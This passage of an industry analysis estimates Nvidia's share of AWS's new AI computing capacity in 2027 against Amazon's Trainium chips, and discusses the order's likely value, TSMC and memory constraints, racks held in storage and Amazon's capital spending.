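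The companies haven't said how long the agreement lasts or whether Amazon may put NVLink in Trainium systems it sells to other companies. If the licence covers only AWS's own data centres, Amazon will have to negotiate again with Nvidia or sell those companies the NeuronLink version.

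## How much of AWS's new capacity will be Nvidia's

In 2027 Nvidia will probably supply about two-fifths of the AI chips that AWS installs, but well over half of the computing power. Counting chips understates Nvidia's share because a newer Nvidia GPU does more arithmetic, has more memory and costs more than a Trainium3.

### One chip every 14 seconds

In October 2026, Andy Jassy gave a rate of one AI accelerator every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. The August plan for 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years averages 1 million a year, about 44% of that rate.

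Nvidia's real share of new chips could be quite different, because Jassy didn't say which chips the figure covers. It presumably includes Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, but it might also include smaller GPUs for graphics and video.

In addition to the 2 million GPUs, AWS will keep receiving GPUs from its March order of 1 million through 2027. If half of the March order arrives in 2027, AWS will receive 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs in total that year, or 67% of the October rate.

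Nvidia's share would be lower if AWS installed more chips each year. If installations grew 40% a year, in line with the sales growth Jassy forecasts for 2027 and 2028, AWS would install about 7.6 million chips over the two years, and 2.5 million Nvidia GPUs would be 33% of them.

The number of chips has barely grown recently, though. Amazon's first-quarter figure of more than 2.1 million chips delivered in 12 months already works out to one every 15 seconds. AWS has been adding computing power mainly by installing better chips, which is another reason not to rely on the count.

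### Nvidia's share in 2025 and 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates each company's AI chip sales in "H100-equivalents", based on how fast each chip can do 8-bit arithmetic compared with Nvidia's H100. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents to all its customers in the last quarter of 2025 and Amazon produced 221,000, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

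Epoch AI estimates that Amazon accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. If Amazon also received 9% of the computing power Nvidia sold, it got about 266,000 H100-equivalents, or 55% of the new AI computing power at AWS.

Nvidia's share for the same quarter is much smaller by number of chips, at 24% if AWS bought only Blackwell Ultra GPUs from Nvidia. A Trainium2 counts as two-thirds of an H100, so Amazon's 221,000 H100-equivalents were about 330,000 chips. A Blackwell Ultra counts as about 2.5 H100s, so AWS would have received about 107,000 of them.

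These shares are very rough. Epoch AI thinks it can mostly rule out Amazon having bought 5% or less of Nvidia's output in 2025, and considers 15% unlikely. Those limits would put Nvidia's share of AWS's new computing power between 40% and 67%. Epoch AI is also less confident about Trainium than about any other chip. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2s, but a month later Amazon gave the number as 1.4 million.

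TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports, based on internal Amazon emails that Business Insider obtained, that AWS expected to receive about $3 billion worth of GB300 racks each month after August 2026. At $4 million a rack, the top of the range that Apple reportedly paid, that is 750 racks or 54,000 GPUs a month. Over a year it would be about 650,000 GPUs, or 29% of a year's chip installations at Amazon's October rate.

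That would leave about 1.6 million chips a year for everything else, close to the 1.7 million Trainium3s that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects for 2026. The match gives the estimate some support, though it is partly luck. AWS also buys Nvidia GPUs in smaller machines, and the emails may cover only some of its racks, so Nvidia's share was probably somewhat above 29%.

### Six ways to measure 2027

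Morgan Stanley has cut its forecast of the number of Trainium3 chips Amazon will get in 2027 to 2 million (Faisal, 2026). The table compares them with 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs, which is half the August order plus half the March order. Its three columns assume different mixes of Nvidia's GPU generations.

| Nvidia's share of AWS's new AI chips in 2027, measured by | All Blackwell Ultra | Half of each | All Rubin |
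|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Electrical power | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| Work done for coding agents | 43% | 57% | 65% |
| Memory bandwidth | 55% | 68% | 75% |
| Purchase price | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 60% | 77% | 84% |

The bandwidth and arithmetic rows use the chip makers' specifications. The row for coding agents assumes that a Trainium3 does as much work as a GB300, as it roughly did in SemiAnalysis's AgentX test. It also assumes that Rubin does 2.5 times as much as either, which is AWS's figure for inference in general. Rubin's share would be much larger if the row used Nvidia's own results.

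The power row is the least certain. Colette Kress's figures for a large Rubin site imply about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. The table assumes 2 kilowatts for Blackwell Ultra and 1.5 for Trainium3. If a Trainium3 needs only 1 kilowatt, Nvidia's share in the middle column rises from 55% to 64%.

The table uses purchase prices of $22,500 for a Trainium3, $61,000 for a Blackwell Ultra and $113,000 for a Rubin. Amazon may pay much less for its own chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $4,000 for each Trainium2, though that estimate probably leaves out the rest of the server. Nvidia's share of Amazon's spending would be even higher if we counted only the chips themselves.

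The 8-bit figure probably overstates Nvidia's contribution because memory often limits inference, while the share of chips understates it. If the GPUs are a mix of Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, Nvidia will probably supply between 55% and 75% of AWS's new AI capacity in 2027.

Modest errors in the forecasts wouldn't change Nvidia's share much. In August Morgan Stanley had expected 2.38 million Trainium3s in 2027, which would make Nvidia's share of chips 39% instead of 43%. The way GPUs are counted could matter more. If AWS's orders counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, as Nvidia did in 2025, the table would contain 750,000 GPU packages, or 27% of the chips.

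Nvidia's share would be higher in 2027 than in late 2025, whether measured by number of chips or by 8-bit arithmetic. Trainium3 supply grows by only 18% in 2027 in Morgan Stanley's forecasts, while AWS's purchases from Nvidia appear to be growing much faster.

The balance could shift back toward Trainium in 2028, when Amazon expects to have Trainium4 in volume. If AWS installed 1 million each of Rubins, Trainium3s and Trainium4s that year, Nvidia would supply a third of the chips and, if Trainium4 meets Amazon's targets, 40% of the memory bandwidth. But AWS tripled its announced Nvidia total in less than six months of 2026, so it may well order more Nvidia GPUs for 2028. Faisal also reports that Trainium4 is falling behind schedule.

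### What the order is worth

SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 costs $53,000. At that price, 2 million GPUs would cost $106 billion before discounts. Press reports have put the order at tens of billions of dollars, which implies an average price below $50,000 per GPU.

AWS could have bought GPUs at that price in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia was then earning $38,000 to $49,000 for each GB300, excluding most of the networking equipment. Large cloud companies also paid less than other buyers. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million depending on the buyer, so the discount for a company like AWS may have been around 9%.

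But newer GPUs cost more. The investment bank HSBC estimated that a GB300 rack cost about 15% more than a GB200 rack, which would bring the price per GPU to $61,000. A Rubin GPU costs almost twice that.

| Assumption | Price per GPU | Price of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 at 2025 prices, without most networking | $38,000 to $49,000 | $76 billion to $98 billion |
| GB200 at SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimate | $53,000 | $106 billion |
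| GB300 at 15% more than a GB200 | $61,000 | $122 billion |
| Half GB300, half Rubin | $87,000 | $174 billion |
| All Rubin, with CPUs and networking | $113,000 | $226 billion |

The last figure is probably too high, since AWS uses its own network cards. But Rubin Ultra pushes the price up. In SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much high-bandwidth memory as Rubin, and memory has become much more expensive.

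The order is most likely worth $120 billion to $200 billion. An estimate of "tens of billions" could be right only if the order is a cheap mix of older GPUs or the companies are counting each package as two GPUs.

Amazon also has to pay for buildings, cooling and power. Based on figures Huang and Kress gave in August, these make up about a third of the cost of a Rubin site, so they would add about $113 billion if the whole order were Rubin GPUs.

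### Whether Nvidia gives Amazon capacity it couldn't get otherwise

TSMC makes the main processors for Trainium3, Rubin and Google's TPUs on its 3-nanometre production lines. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of these lines' output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and PCs. TSMC can't expand quickly because it first has to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to last another two years.

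Peter DeSantis has called supply from TSMC the main challenge for Trainium4, according to TechSpot. Morgan Stanley's forecasts also reflect the shortage, as the bank cut its 2027 estimate for Trainium3 by 380,000 chips between August and December 2026. Faisal says TSMC's capacity, components and data-centre infrastructure all limit production.

Buying Blackwell Ultra GPUs avoids part of this problem. TSMC makes them on an older process, so they don't take 3-nanometre capacity away from Trainium3. Amazon therefore couldn't replace these GPUs by ordering more of its own chips.

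Rubin and Trainium3 compete for the same TSMC lines, and TSMC has promised part of that capacity to Nvidia. If AWS bought fewer Rubins, Nvidia could sell them to another cloud company, so Amazon wouldn't automatically get more Trainium3s. Buying from Nvidia is therefore the only sure way for Amazon to benefit from Nvidia's share of TSMC's output, although Nvidia's orders are one reason Amazon's own share is small.

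Much the same is true of memory. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expected that ratio to approach four with the next generation. Trainium3 and Nvidia's GPUs both need high-bandwidth memory, but a finished GPU comes with memory that Nvidia has already secured.

A third possible limit is advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC or another company joins the processor to its memory. Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing, partly because Amazon can use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium chips. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's main packaging process to fall in 2027 as AMD's rises. Nvidia could still get more packaging in 2027 than in 2026 because TSMC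 is adding capacity.

#### Electricity

Amazon is short of electricity, and Nvidia can't fix that. The 3.5 million chips in the 2027 comparison would need about 6.6 gigawatts if the Nvidia GPUs were half Blackwell Ultra and half Rubin. Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts in the 12 months to autumn 2025, and some of that went to ordinary servers. It is building faster now. Jassy said in July 2026 that Amazon was on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*.

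Amazon would also have to install a chip every nine seconds, 56% faster than in October 2026, to install 3.5 million in a year. Some of the chips it receives in 2027 may therefore not be used until 2028.

When power is scarce, AWS should prefer the chip that does the most work per kilowatt. On the same rough figures as the table, Trainium3 does about a third more agent work per kilowatt than Blackwell Ultra, and Rubin does about a third more than Trainium3. AWS would therefore have good reason to use its limited power for Rubins even if Trainium3s were cheaper to run. It would have less reason to buy more Blackwell Ultras, except for customers who need Nvidia's software.

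### Nvidia racks in storage

In October 2026 Business Insider reported that Amazon was taking ownership of Nvidia racks before its data centres could use them. AWS used to take ownership only when a finished rack reached the data centre, according to TechSpot. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership earlier in the supply chain and pays sooner.

According to the August emails behind the report, about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks was expected that month and about $3 billion worth in each later month. Some American sites had room for the racks but not enough electricity, so Amazon stored the racks in warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast of when Amazon would install them all.

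An Amazon spokesperson confirmed part of this, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026), a German summary. The spokesperson said Amazon regularly stores finished hardware near its data centres and called this common practice, but denied that Amazon as a whole lacked a predictable way to install the racks. TechSpot and SecurityDog both rely on Business Insider, so neither independently corroborates its account.

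The report is probably right about early ownership and storage. The emails don't show how many racks were waiting or for how long, so it is harder to tell how serious the problem is. A company that installs thousands of racks will always have some in storage. Jassy's claim that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it could also be true, because racks in a warehouse haven't been installed yet.

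SecurityDog explains that Amazon feared losing scarce hardware to other buyers. Paying early reduces that risk at little cost. If Amazon's cost of capital is 5% a year, owning a $4 million rack for three extra months costs about $50,000 in interest. If a powered site had to wait three months for a rack, Amazon would lose up to $1.7 million in rent at AWS's summer 2026 price for 72 B200s. Paying early becomes expensive if racks sit unused for so long that newer chips reduce what customers will pay for them.

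The stored racks are also the best public evidence that Amazon is buying Nvidia's chips on a large scale, not just announcing plans to. They don't show whether any of the GB300s belong to the August order. Kress said shipments for that order start in August 2026, but the racks could equally be part of the March order.

### Paying for it

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The total includes warehouses, robots and satellites as well as data centres. Amazon had planned to spend $200 billion. Fierce Network attributes the $20 billion increase to higher memory prices, so the extra spending adds little computing capacity.

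Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, but its purchases of property and equipment, after proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion. As a result, free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier to an outflow of $42.4 billion.

Jassy expects capital spending to rise substantially again in 2027. It was already $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 鲍, a pace of just over $300 billion a year. If the August order is worth $120 billion to $200 billion, it would take up a fifth to a third of spending across 2027 and 2028 at that pace.

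Amazon has looked for ways to spread the cost. In October, The News International's *Amazon seeks to offload billions of Nvidia chips to investors* (2026) reported talks about moving roughly $8 billion worth of Grace Blackwell chips to outside investors and leasing them back. Deutscher's *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (2026) covers the same plan. Amazon would get cash at once and pay for the chips over several years. The amount is about equal to the combined August and September figure for GB300 racks in the emails, so a single deal of this size would help only briefly.

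#### Investors' doubts and Jassy's reply

Amazon's shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on 29 October, Bishop (2026) reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*. Earnings had missed analysts' estimates, and D'Innocenzio adds that investors were worried about how much cash Amazon was spending on AI. Alphabet's weak growth and heavy spending had alarmed them the day before.

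Jassy answered that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon could afford the investment. He forecast that AWS's sales would grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. He also distinguished AWS from companies that only host GPUs or rent out data-centre space for short periods. He said AWS's long-term returns didn't depend on chips being scarce, because its customers use its storage, databases and ordinary computing alongside AI.

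If AWS grew 40% in both years, its annual sales would rise from $184 billion to about $361 billion. If it also kept its third-quarter operating margin of 39%, its annual operating profit would rise by about $68 billion. That is a large return, but Amazon may spend more than $600 billion on capital projects over the same two years. Depreciation on that equipment will reduce the margin unless prices or efficiency rise.

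Jassy's demand forecast looks safer for 2027 than for 2028. He said in July that Amazon wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027 (Fortune, 2026), and AWS's $578 billion backlog supports this. In 2028, supply may catch up while AWS is still installing GPUs from the August order. If rental prices fell then, AWS would lose more on an expensive Nvidia GPU than on a Trainium3 that does similar work, so it would have a strong reason to cut its Nvidia purchases first.
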